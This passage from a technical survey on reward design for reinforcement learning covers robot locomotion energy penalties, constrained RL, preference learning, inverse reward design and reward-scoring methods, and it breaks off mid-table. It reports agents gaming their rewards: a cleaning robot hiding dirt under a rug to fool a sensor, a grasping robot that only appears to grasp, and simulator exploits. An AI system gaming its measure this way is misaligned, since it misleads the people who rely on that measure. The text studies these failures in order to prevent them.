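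The Go2 trotted at every commanded speed, whereas animals change gait. Kordos and colleagues suggest this may be because their penalty is based on energy per second, with no adjustment for distance. At the same cost of transport, a robot moving at 0.4 m/s uses a quarter of the power it uses at 1.6 m/s, so a better gait at low speed raises its reward only a quarter as much. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Kotecha, Nair and Kolathaya, 2025) did produce gait changes with a reward that named no gait. Its planner chose the timing of the legs along with the motor commands, and in simulation it cut energy use by an average of up to 36 per cent. However, the robot had already learned several gaits from rewards that prescribed them, so the energy term only had to influence which of them the planner chose.

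An energy cost alone did not even make the Go2 efficient. When Kordos and colleagues kept the energy cost but removed their limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities, the robot learned to exploit the simulator. Its cost of transport was 1.53, higher than with no energy cost, and it broke at least one limit on more than half the steps.

### Hand-written style terms

A designer who knows which motions are unacceptable can penalise each of them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, trained two robots to cross stepping stones, beams and gaps. The reward had 14 terms for ANYmal-D, which has four legs, and 16 for GR-1, a humanoid. Some terms describe the task and some protect the motors, while others concern style, such as penalties for slipping feet, stomping and a tilted body. In general, each term adds a feature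 of the motion $f_i$ multiplied by a weight $w_i$:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \sum_i w_i f_i.$$

The weights in these two rewards range from 0.00000025 to 200, but their sizes are a poor guide to their importance. The smallest multiplies the square of joint acceleration, which can be very large. A joint accelerating at 800 radians per second squared, the limit that Kordos and colleagues set for the Go2, would incur a penalty of 0.16 per step. If all 12 of ANYmal-D's joints did so at once, the penalty would be 1.92, compared with a reward of 5 for following the commanded speed perfectly.

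Only the ratios between weights matter, so 14 terms leave 13 weights to choose. Trying three values of each in every combination would take about 1.6 million training runs. Changing one weight at a time would take 26 but would miss any weights that work only in combination. He et al. report that training can take several days and that this makes tuning inefficient. The weights don't carry over to a new robot either. The penalty for approaching a joint's torque limit is a hundred times larger for ANYmal-D than for GR-1, while the penalty for approaching a joint's position limit is ten times smaller.

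Style terms can work well once someone has found good weights. In the experiments of Escontrela and colleagues, they stopped the vibration and reduced the cost of transport to between a quarter and a ninth of its former value. They also let the robot break a rule when doing so avoids something worse. GR-1 loses 5 for each step with both feet off the ground, which discourages hopping. But on a row of stepping stones, with no room to put its left foot down, the real robot hopped, swapped feet in mid-air and reached the next stone. During training, the penalty for a fall had been 200, the same as for 40 steps in the air.

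The usual problem with a style term is that it rewards one way of doing the task as an end in itself. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, rewarded a small humanoid for keeping each swinging foot within a centimetre of a target height of 3 centimetres. That suits a flat floor, but they point out that stairs need higher steps. On stairs, the robot would lose reward for lifting its feet as high as it should.

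### Penalties and limits

An agent will still do something that is penalized whenever the reward it gains exceeds the penalty, while a limit rules the behavior out. In an invented example, a robot can deliver 10 parcels an hour with a careful gait that never exceeds its motors' torque limit, or 14 with a fast gait that exceeds it 30 times.

| Reward per parcel | Penalty per violation | Careful gait | Fast gait | Best under the penalty | Best under a limit of zero violations |
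|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 11 | Fast | Careful |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | Careful | Careful |
| 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 22 | Fast | Careful |

In the first row, the fast gait earns more reward even after the penalty. Doubling the penalty solves this, but doubling the reward for a parcel would bring the problem back. The limit gives the same result in every row because it doesn't allow the fast gait. However, if the route included a kerb that no gait could climb without one violation, a robot with a limit of zero would deliver nothing, whereas a robot with a penalty would lose 0.2 and carry on. The designer wants the rule to allow GR-1's hop, but may not want it to allow an overheated motor.

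In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states the limit separately from the reward. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return $J_R$ among those whose expected cost $J_C$ is at most $b$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le b.$$

The cost might be the energy used in an episode or the number of violations. Because $J_C$ is an average, a policy can keep it within the limit $b$ even if the cost of some episodes exceeds $b$.

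### Ending the episode

Another way to impose a limit is to end the episode when the robot breaks it. Kordos and colleagues used a softer version introduced by Chane-Sane and colleagues. The simulation continues after a violation, but the learner treats the episode as ending with a probability $\delta$ that grows with the size of the violation, up to 0.25 for the limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, changes of command and body tilt. It multiplies both the current reward and the weight of all later rewards by $1-\delta$. It also measures each violation against a running average of the worst recent ones, so a small excess raises $\delta$ more as the robot improves.

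Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, for a return of 100. A single violation at $\delta = 0.25$ reduces that to 75, and violating the limit this badly at every step reduces it to about 2.9. Each violation removes a share of the robot's remaining return, so the penalty rises automatically if the designer doubles the task reward. In the parcel example, a penalty of this kind that put the careful gait ahead in the second row would have kept it ahead in the third. The robot would still gain from a violation that raised its later return by more than a third.

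Kordos and colleagues also tried ordinary penalties for exceeding the same limits. Only one of three penalty weights produced a stable trot, and the robot trained with it broke the torque limit about 15 times as often as the one trained with terminations. Its worst excess was about 14 times as large. They trained only three robots per penalty weight, compared with 12 for their main method, and a finer search might have found a better weight.

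Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out which problem a learner solves when violations shorten the future in this way. The learner maximises reward weighted by the probability of surviving to collect it. This objective suits limits that apply at every moment, such as torque, but can be badly wrong for a budget that accumulates, such as fuel. In one version of the method, an episode with total violation $G$ survives with probability $e^{-G}$. Suppose a policy violates its limits in one episode in a hundred. The average survival probability is about 0.99 whether $G$ in that episode is 5 or 500, but the average violation rises from 0.05 to 5. Milosevic and colleagues also stress that the method offers no hard guarantee about any single action. It shapes the policy during training but does not prevent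 the finished robot from exceeding a limit.

The method also depends on positive rewards. On the three-by-three grid with the flower bed, every step gives −1 and the best return is −4. If a designer ended the episode to punish the agent for stepping on the flowers, the agent could walk straight to the centre and finish with −2, so trampling the flowers would be the best policy.

### An energy budget for a humanoid

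Huang and colleagues applied a budget to BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall. In simulation, with a commanded speed of 0.1 m/s, they limited its motors to 60 joules per 24-second episode, or 2.5 watts. A second limit required the robot to move symmetrically. They enforced both with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the program adjusts during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(J_C - b)\}.$$

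The weight rises while the robot is over budget and falls when it is under, at a rate set by $\beta$. (The update printed in the paper has a minus sign in place of the plus, which would lower the weight whenever the robot overspent.)

A budget in joules is easier to choose than a weight. A robot trained without the limit used about 100 joules, so Huang and colleagues tried 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They chose 60, the lowest at which the robot still learned to stay up in the time allowed. They also tried fixed energy penalties with nine weights. Small weights saved little energy, and large ones made the robot unstable. On the real robot, at similar speeds, average motor power was 1.7 watts with the budget, 3.9 with a fixed penalty and 9.1 with a model predictive controller. BRUCE walked with straighter knees and lighter steps, though no term specified either.

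These results don't show that a limit can express more than a penalty can, since the multiplier is a penalty weight. The limit's advantage may be that the multiplier starts at zero and changes during training, so the robot can learn to walk before energy matters much, as the Go2 did under its rising energy weight. The comparison included only penalties with fixed weights, so it can't separate the benefit of a limit from the benefit of a gradual start.

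The budget also replaced very little of the hand-written reward, which kept 12 weighted terms, including the one for foot height. When Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance, the robot fell sooner, and no method they tried met the self-collision limit. They suspect that a humanoid, with its small base of support, has few ways of walking that satisfy many limits at once.

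### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

A limit or a penalty works only if it covers the right behaviour. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. A simulated robot can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover a dirty square with a rug. The designer wants the dirt in the bin, but the robot's reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, including covered ones.

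Covering all four squares and taking all the dirt to the bin each raise the count by 4 over an episode, so the two policies would tie without discounting. Osei used a discount factor of 0.95, which favours covering because the robot reaches the next dirty square sooner if it skips the trip to the bin. The reward is therefore misspecified, though only by a narrow margin. After 500 episodes of training, the robot covered two squares and delivered no dirt to the bin.

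Osei then subtracted a penalty of $\lambda = 2$ each time the robot covered dirt, and once more if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Ignoring a shaping term, covering a square now earns $1-\lambda = -1$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it would have earned 0.5, so a robot with no time to reach the bin would still have hidden the dirt. After 800 episodes with the larger penalty, the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Both robots had a sensor score of 23 out of 24, so the difference between them would not have been visible from the sensor alone.

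The penalty doesn't explain all of the second robot's improvement. Half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the first robot. Osei also tested only one layout.

Osei's own accounting reveals a further problem. In this environment, the rise in the sensor count always equals the number of units delivered plus the number of penalised events. For the second robot, the figures are 3 = 2 + 1. It covered nothing, so the one penalised event must be a unit that it picked up and never delivered, although Osei writes that the robot abandoned none. Discounting may have contributed. Picking up dirt earns 1 at once, while the penalty of 2 comes at the end. If the end is at least 14 steps away, the discounted penalty is less than 1, so picking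 up dirt and keeping it is better than leaving it on the floor. (Delivering it would be better still.)

The word "constrained" in the paper's title refers to this fixed penalty. Osei also describes a true limit, under which the program would block further concealment after $K$ penalised events. The accounting then guarantees that deliveries are at least the rise in the sensor count minus $K$, but Osei hasn't tested this version. With $K=0$ the robot couldn't fool the sensor, although it could satisfy the limit by doing nothing. In either version, the designer has to know about the rug before training starts.

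### Learning a style from examples

Some styles are easier to show than to describe. Escontrela and colleagues started with 4.5 seconds of motion recorded from a German Shepherd as it paced, trotted, cantered and turned in place. They converted the dog's movements to fit the A1's body and trained a neural network, called the discriminator, to tell the dog's motion from the robot's. Training repeats four steps:

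1. The policy moves the simulated robot, which produces pairs of consecutive states $(s, s')$.
2. The discriminator $D$ learns to output 1 for pairs from the recordings and −1 for pairs from the robot.
3. The program turns the discriminator's output for each of the robot's pairs into a style reward.
4. The policy learns from a weighted sum of the task reward and the style reward, with weights of 0.35 and 0.65.

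The discriminator minimises its squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{dog}}\big[(D(s,s')-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[(D(s,s')+1)^2\big],$$

plus a term that keeps training steady. The style reward is

$$r^s = \max\big[0,\ 1 - 0.25\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big],$$

so outputs of 1, 0 and −1 give rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0. As the robot's motion improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences. If the two became identical, its best output would be 0 everywhere and the style reward would settle at 0.75.

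The discriminator receives only two consecutive states at a time, so the robot doesn't have to copy a clip from start to finish. It can combine movements and move at speeds that aren't in the recordings. At a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s it paced, moving both legs on one side together, and at 1.7 m/s it trotted. When the command jumped from 1 to 2 m/s, it went from a pace to a canter. No reward term linked a gait to a speed, but the recorded states include the dog's velocity, so the discriminator could probably learn which leg movements go with which speeds. A robot that used only one gait would also be easy to distinguish from the dog.

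The robot with example motions had the lowest cost of transport of the three, but it fell short of all four commanded speeds by 0.03 to 0.09 m/s. One would expect this, because the two rewards are summed and the robot can give up a little task reward for a more dog-like motion. If $w^v$ is 1, an error of 0.09 m/s lowers the weighted task reward by about 0.03, which a rise of 0.05 in the style reward is enough to offset.

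Escontrela and colleagues attribute the efficiency to evolution, which has given dogs gaits that use little energy. The A1 has different proportions and motors instead of muscles, so the most efficient gait for a dog may not be the most efficient for the robot. The team could have tested this by training a robot on only the task reward and an energy penalty, but they didn't. Their figures can't be compared with those for the Go2, because the two teams measured energy differently. The recordings also don't help on stairs or in deep mulch, where a robot may need movements the dog never made.

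### The designer's beliefs about the means

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the agent can still choose | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cost | A measure of power and one weight | Any motion, if the result is worth the energy | Standing still, or too little effort on hard ground |
| Style terms | A formula and a weight for each feature | Any motion, at a price for each departure | Weights that conflict or suit only one robot |
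| Limits | A measurable quantity and a threshold | Anything within the limit | No workable behaviour, or a loophole that nobody listed |
| Example motions | Recordings of a similar body and one weight | New combinations of the recorded movements | Habits that suit the demonstrator, and weaker task performance |

Each of these methods builds in an assumption about how the agent should do the task, and that assumption may be wrong. Earlier work had limited how long each foot stays in the air and how many feet touch the ground together, to make the gait look natural. Kordos and colleagues tested this assumption by training the Go2 with and without these gait limits, and with and without the energy penalty.

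| | Cost of transport | Terrain level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.18 | 3.72 |
| Gait limits only | 0.94 | 3.33 |
| Energy cost only | 0.28 | 3.11 |
| Both | 0.43 | 2.65 |

Without an energy cost, the gait limits made the robot somewhat more efficient. With an energy cost, they kept the robot bounding and made it use about 50 per cent more energy than without them. The robot also could not handle terrain as difficult. Three different air-time thresholds gave no better result. The limits were a passable substitute for an unstated preference for efficiency, but they made the results worse once the energy cost expressed that preference directly.

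An energy cost also reflects a designer's belief about how the robot should move, and in simulation it lowered the terrain level the robot could reach. But because energy is a physical quantity, the gait the cost favours can change with the body. Kordos and colleagues trained two other four-legged robots, Spot and ANYmal C, after resetting the limits to suit their motors and adjusting the energy weight for their mass. Both learned to trot in simulation, with costs of transport of 0.29 and 0.33. If another robot used the least energy when bounding, the same reward would favour bounding. A designer who had written a trot into the reward would have to notice the mistake and remove it.

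## Taking the terms and weights from people's judgements

He et al. needed weights for 14 terms to train one robot, and Huang et al. had to choose a foot height in centimetres. Many people who couldn't write such a reward can still tell which of two walks is better, or explain why foot height matters. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a method for people with no training in reinforcement learning to build a reward from such judgements and explanations.

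### Asking why until the ends remain

The designer starts by listing everything the task seems to require, then asks why each item matters. The designer adds the answers to the list and asks the same question about them, until the remaining objectives matter for their own sake. For a car that plans its route, avoiding traffic and roadworks matters because it saves time. Avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient roads matter because they save money, and driving smoothly matters because passengers dislike being thrown about.

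The same question would have been useful for BRUCE, the humanoid that lost reward if it didn't lift its feet to 3 centimetres. The robot should lift its feet to avoid tripping, and tripping matters because it causes damage and delay. A reward based on damage and delay would not penalise high steps on stairs.

Shi and Knox let the designer decide when to stop asking questions. If the designer stops too early, the reward still contains a means to an end. Asking one question too many leads to something like happiness, which no sensor measures.

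Next, the designer chooses a measure for each objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds, its cost in dollars and the passenger's satisfaction rating. If an agent could game one measure, Shi and Knox suggest using several, chosen so that the agent could game all of them at once only by behaving much as the designer wants.

This usually produces more measures than the reward needs, so the designer draws a diagram of which ones cause which. The designer can leave out a measure if the chosen set already accounts for all its direct causes. Suppose hard braking and sharp cornering are the only causes of discomfort. If logging each costs 1 and surveying passengers about discomfort costs 5, the designer should log both and skip the survey. If logging each cost 3, the survey would be cheaper. For larger diagrams, Shi and Knox show that a standard network-flow algorithm finds the cheapest sufficient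 set.

This step partly undoes the first one, because it can replace a goal with the things that cause it. A car rewarded only for gentle braking and cornering gets no reward for keeping the cabin at a bearable temperature. The survey would have shown that the cabin was too hot or too cold, but the diagram doesn't include temperature.

### Seven questions about time and money

The last step sets the weights. Suppose two measures remain, and the reward for a trip is

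$$w_1 \times \text{minutes saved} + w_2 \times \text{dollars saved}.$$

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can picture the pair $(w_1, w_2)$ as an arrow and ignore its length. If neither weight is negative, the arrow points between 0 degrees, where only time counts, and 90 degrees, where only money counts.

Each question offers a choice between two invented trips, and the answer rules out part of the range. The best question halves the range. To test whether the arrow lies above or below an angle $\phi$, the designer offers a choice between $\tan\phi$ minutes and one dollar. The table shows this for a person who values 10 dollars and 20 minutes equally.

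| Question | Minutes offered against $10 | Choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | Money | 45° |
| 2 | 24.1 | Time | 22.5° |
| 3 | 15.0 | Money | 11.3° |
| 4 | 18.7 | Money | 5.6° |
| 5 | 21.1 | Time | 2.8° |
| 6 | 19.9 | Money | 1.4° |
| 7 | 20.5 | Time | 0.7° |

After seven answers, the designer knows that this person values 10 dollars at between 19.9 and 20.5 minutes. If either weight could be negative, the search would start from the full circle and need two more questions. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms. A person can answer each question in a moment, whereas trying out a set of weights on a robot can take days of training.

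The units affect how precisely a range of 0.7 degrees determines the value of money in time. If the designer had measured time in hours, this person's arrow would lie at about 2 degrees. Seven questions would still leave a range of 0.7 degrees, but the value of 10 dollars could be anywhere from 15 to 22 minutes.

Shi and Knox present a process and its theory but report no trial with people. Their guarantee assumes that every answer is right. In question 6, the two options differ by about 8 seconds of this person's time, and few people could choose between them reliably. A wrong answer permanently removes the true weights from the range. It also never produces a contradiction, because each question splits the remaining range, so either answer fits all the earlier ones. Shi and Knox consider this an advantage because they never have to resolve conflicting answers. A designer who expects mistakes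 should repeat some questions, even though repetition is wasteful under the method's assumptions.

### Learning a reward from video clips

Shi and Knox's method still requires someone to name what matters. Most people would struggle to do that for a backflip, though they can recognize a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips and trained a neural network on their choices to produce a reward.

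Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total rewards that the network assigns to the two clips. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person prefers the first clip with probability

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

If the totals are equal, each clip has an even chance. A lead of 1 raises the first clip's chance to 73 per cent and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the choices people made, by minimising the sum of $-\log \hat P$ over those choices. Because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons, Christiano and colleagues also assume that one answer in ten is random, so the predicted chance cannot exceed 95 per cent.

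The agent learns from the current reward network while people compare clips of its latest behaviour and the network learns from all the comparisons so far. In this way, a simulated hopper learned to do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The researchers made the 900 comparisons used in training in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Among other things, this reward multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that increased with height. It worked too, but the team found the result much less elegant.

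Comparisons between clips of equal length don't fully determine the reward, because adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes none of them. In a task of fixed length, the constant doesn't affect the best policy either. In a task that ends when the robot falls, however, a positive constant acts like the hopper's survival bonus, and a negative one could make falling early the best policy. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks, though they did so for a different reason, which was that ending an episode when the robot falls already gives the learner some information about the goal.

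People also can't judge what a video doesn't show. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, which are invisible in a clip. OpenAI describes a more serious case, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The learned reward was misspecified, because it scored this behaviour at least as highly as a real grasp. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

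The learned reward is also unreliable for behaviour that people haven't judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips had covered only part of the game. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

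### When people judge what will happen next

Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes that people compare the reward within each clip. But a person who watches a robot stumble at the end of a clip may well mark the clip down for the fall they expect next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption on real judgements in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They found that even when pairs of clips had the same difference in reward, people's choices depended on where the clips started and ended.

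Marklund and colleagues, whose three-state example showed how badly an agent can behave when it treats a means as an end, work out what this habit does to the learned reward. In their model, a person judges a clip by the reward within it plus the value $V$ of its final state, which is the reward they expect to follow. Suppose the clips are single steps from the same state $s$, one leading to $s'$ and the other to $s''$. The person and the learner then have different comparisons in mind:

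| | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| What the person compares | $r(s) + V(s')$ | $r(s) + V(s'')$ |
| What the learner assumes | $\hat r(s) + \hat r(s')$ | $\hat r(s) + \hat r(s'')$ |

The first term is the same for both clips, so it cancels. With unlimited data, the learner can match the person's choices only if

$$\hat r(s') - \hat r(s'') = V(s') - V(s'').$$

If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, the same equation holds for every pair, so the learned reward $\hat r$ equals the value function $V$ plus a constant (Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 2). The learner learns nothing separate about the reward, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. In the paper's three-state example, an agent trained on this reward would stay at the instrumental goal forever.

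Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so they lead to a mixture of reward and value. This mixture may still be unsafe, because in the same example a small share of value was enough to ruin the agent's behaviour. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The agent had to cross a ladder and fetch a key to finish the level, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because it received the learned reward for being close to success.

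The same habit can also help. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car. People tended to favour any progress towards passing, and an agent trained on their judgements did better than one trained on the game's own score. Christiano and colleagues also found that simulated robots trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. But a program made those comparisons by adding up the true reward in each clip, so human expectations can't explain the result. The network learned only from totals for whole clips, and it may have spread the credit over everything in them.

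A designer can reduce the problem by choosing pairs of clips that end in the same state, because the expected future is then the same for both and does not affect the comparison. On the three-by-three grid with the flower bed, one clip could show the agent reaching the goal along the edge and the other across the flowers. A preference for the edge could then only be about the route. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose such pairs after a simulation in which larger expected futures made the reward slower to learn. Such pairs can be hard to find, since two clips of a walking robot almost never end in exactly the same position.

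### A written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward is also a judgement, made by someone thinking of particular situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. If the designer never thought about lava, the robot can't infer from the lack of a penalty whether it should walk on lava.

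They write both the true reward and the written one as weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote and $\tilde M$ the environment they had in mind. Planning with $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ produces some behaviour, and $\tilde\phi$ is the average of each feature under that behaviour. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they are thinking of. The probability that the true weights are $w$ is then

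$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

The numerator is large if the behaviour produced by the written reward would also score well under $w$. The denominator $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same quantity over every reward the designer could have written, so a $w$ that gives all behaviour a high score doesn't get a high probability for that reason alone. $P(w)$ is the robot's belief about $w$ before seeing the written reward, and $\beta$ represents the designer's assumed skill.

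Suppose a designer wrote the penalty of −1 per step for a grid with no flowers, and the robot later has to work on the map where going round the flower bed takes two extra steps. No behaviour in the original grid involved flowers, so the weight for flowers has no effect on the fraction, and the robot's belief about that weight doesn't change. Say the robot considers −3, 0 and 3 equally likely.

| Weight for stepping on flowers | Return across | Return around |
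|---|---|---|
| −3 | −7 | −6 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | −1 | −6 |
| Average | −4 | −6 |
| Worst case | −7 | −6 |

A robot that plans for the average of the possible rewards tramples the flowers, just as it would if it took the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which goes around the flower bed.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the written reward favoured dirt over grass on the way to a target. The test maps also contained 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate sensor reading for lava. In a harder one, it received 50 numbers for each square and no terrain label. In both, a robot that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than one that followed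 the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and the target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The robot that used inverse reward design faced a harder inference, because it had to find a weighted sum of features that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

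The method avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the middle square held something worth 3 to the designer, the cautious robot would still go around it and earn −6 instead of −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids a giant pot of gold, and they suggest that the robot ask the designer when it is unsure. How cautious the robot is also depends on the range of weights it considers. With −1, 0 and 1 in place of −3, 0 and 3, the worst case for crossing would be −5, which is better than the −6 for going around, so the robot would trample the flowers.

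The researchers chose the written rewards themselves or drew them at random instead of asking designers to write them, so the experiment doesn't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes. The method also has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which is manageable on a small grid but takes a lot of computation for a walking robot.

### Scoring a reward against a ranking

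Someone who already has a reward function may only want to know whether it agrees with an expert. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduce a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An expert ranks some examples of behaviour, the program ranks the same examples by return, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree:

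$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the expert. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means every pair is reversed.

In their example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A driving style that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences on the other five pairs, so the score is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Setting the return for a crash below −90 would correct the ranking.

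A reversal lowers the score more than a tie does. Suppose an expert ranks three walks on the flower-bed grid: first a careful route along the edge, then a route across the flowers, and last a ten-step wander to the goal. With a reward of −1 per step on the original map, the first two tie and the score is 0.82. On the map where the careful route takes two extra steps, the reward reverses their order and the score is 0.33. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score in tasks that never end, provided the examples in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states.

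Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people who work with or have studied reinforcement learning. They used the food-and-water grid on which Booth and colleagues had shown how often practitioners make mistakes when writing rewards by hand. In each round, participants saw two reward functions and a ranking of 12 examples, and had to choose the better reward function.

| Information given | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) |
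|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the score | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the score and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the score, 55 per cent of the participants did no better than chance. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task metric, so the study shows that the score helps people when the ranking is right, but not how well it works when a fallible person supplies the ranking. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a mistaken ranking would make a bad reward look good.

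The score can't detect a fault that the ranked examples don't show. If the expert ranked only the careful route and the wander, the reward of −1 per step would score 1 on both maps, and nobody would learn that it sends the robot across the flowers. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using clearly different kinds of examples, and they collect theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. But an agent trained for longer may discover behaviour that none of those agents produced. The score also gives every pair the same weight. With 148 pairs, one reversal lowers the score only from 1 to 0.99, even if that pair includes the behaviour the agent will eventually choose.

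### From scoring weights to learning them

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of clips. Participants saw 15 of those pairs. They could all see the return their weights gave to each clip, and six of them also saw the score.

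Agents trained with participants' final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the participants had seen the score and 20 per cent if they hadn't. These averages are rough because the groups were small. For the five people without the score, the standard error was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if agents trained with one person's weights landed almost every time and those trained with the other four people's almost never did. Seeing the score only slightly reduced the work, with participants adjusting their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

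Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program learn the weights from all 148 comparisons. They tried Christiano and colleagues' logistic loss and a new one, Soft-TAC, based on the score. The losses differ mainly on pairs that the current weights get badly wrong. The logistic loss keeps pushing the weights to correct such a pair, while Soft-TAC barely changes them. This limits the effect of an expert's mistakes, but a correct judgement about something rare, such as a crash, could also have little effect.

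In Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC reached a success rate of 70 per cent and the logistic loss 50 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where the program learned how much to reward progress along the track from 1,429 pairs of laps. The logistic loss settled on a weight of 0.5 and Soft-TAC on 7.0, compared with a default of 1.0. The average lap took 277.7 seconds with the logistic loss, 270.7 with Soft-TAC and 276.0 with the default. (The program had labelled the faster lap in each pair as the better one, so this was a test of the losses and not of anyone's judgement.)

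On two other tasks, agents trained on learned rewards did far worse than agents trained on the standard ones. For a simulated hopper, Muslimani and colleagues trained a separate network on each annotator's ratings, which gave about 5,700 pairs per person. The agents reached an average return of 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with the logistic loss, compared with 2,540 with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues had nearly matched the true reward on similar tasks with only 700 comparisons. One likely reason for the difference is that their annotators kept judging new behaviour as the agent improved, whereas Muslimani and colleagues used ratings from an existing dataset.

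## Testing a reward and diagnosing its failures

Most designers test a reward by training an agent on it, whether a person writes the weights or a program learns them. If the agent does the wrong thing, they change the reward and train again. Nearly all the experts Booth and colleagues surveyed had worked this way. In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports the same of all eight groups of driving researchers who described their methods to him and his colleagues.

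Trial and error tests the reward together with the learning algorithm and its settings. A failed run could be due to any of the three, and a successful run shows only that one combination of them worked.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

To see what trial and error leads to, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each with the food-and-water grid, which they call Hungry Thirsty. Most were PhD students, and all had worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it counts as hungry unless it ate on the previous step. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The task metric was again the number of steps without hunger,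 out of 200.

Every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward that matches this metric exactly, but 97 per cent of the participants added some shaping. Sixteen of the 30 (53 per cent) submitted a reward that didn't encode the task. When the food and water were in opposite corners, even the best policy under any of these 16 rewards did worse on the metric than the best policy under the simple reward. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners. The program picked a new layout at random for each agent, so a participant could easily miss the fault.

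The most common mistake was to score each situation separately. About 83 per cent of participants ranked the four conditions from worst to best and chose numbers to match. Participant 25 reasoned that being hungry and thirsty is worst, that being neither is best, and that quenching thirst matters more than eating:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
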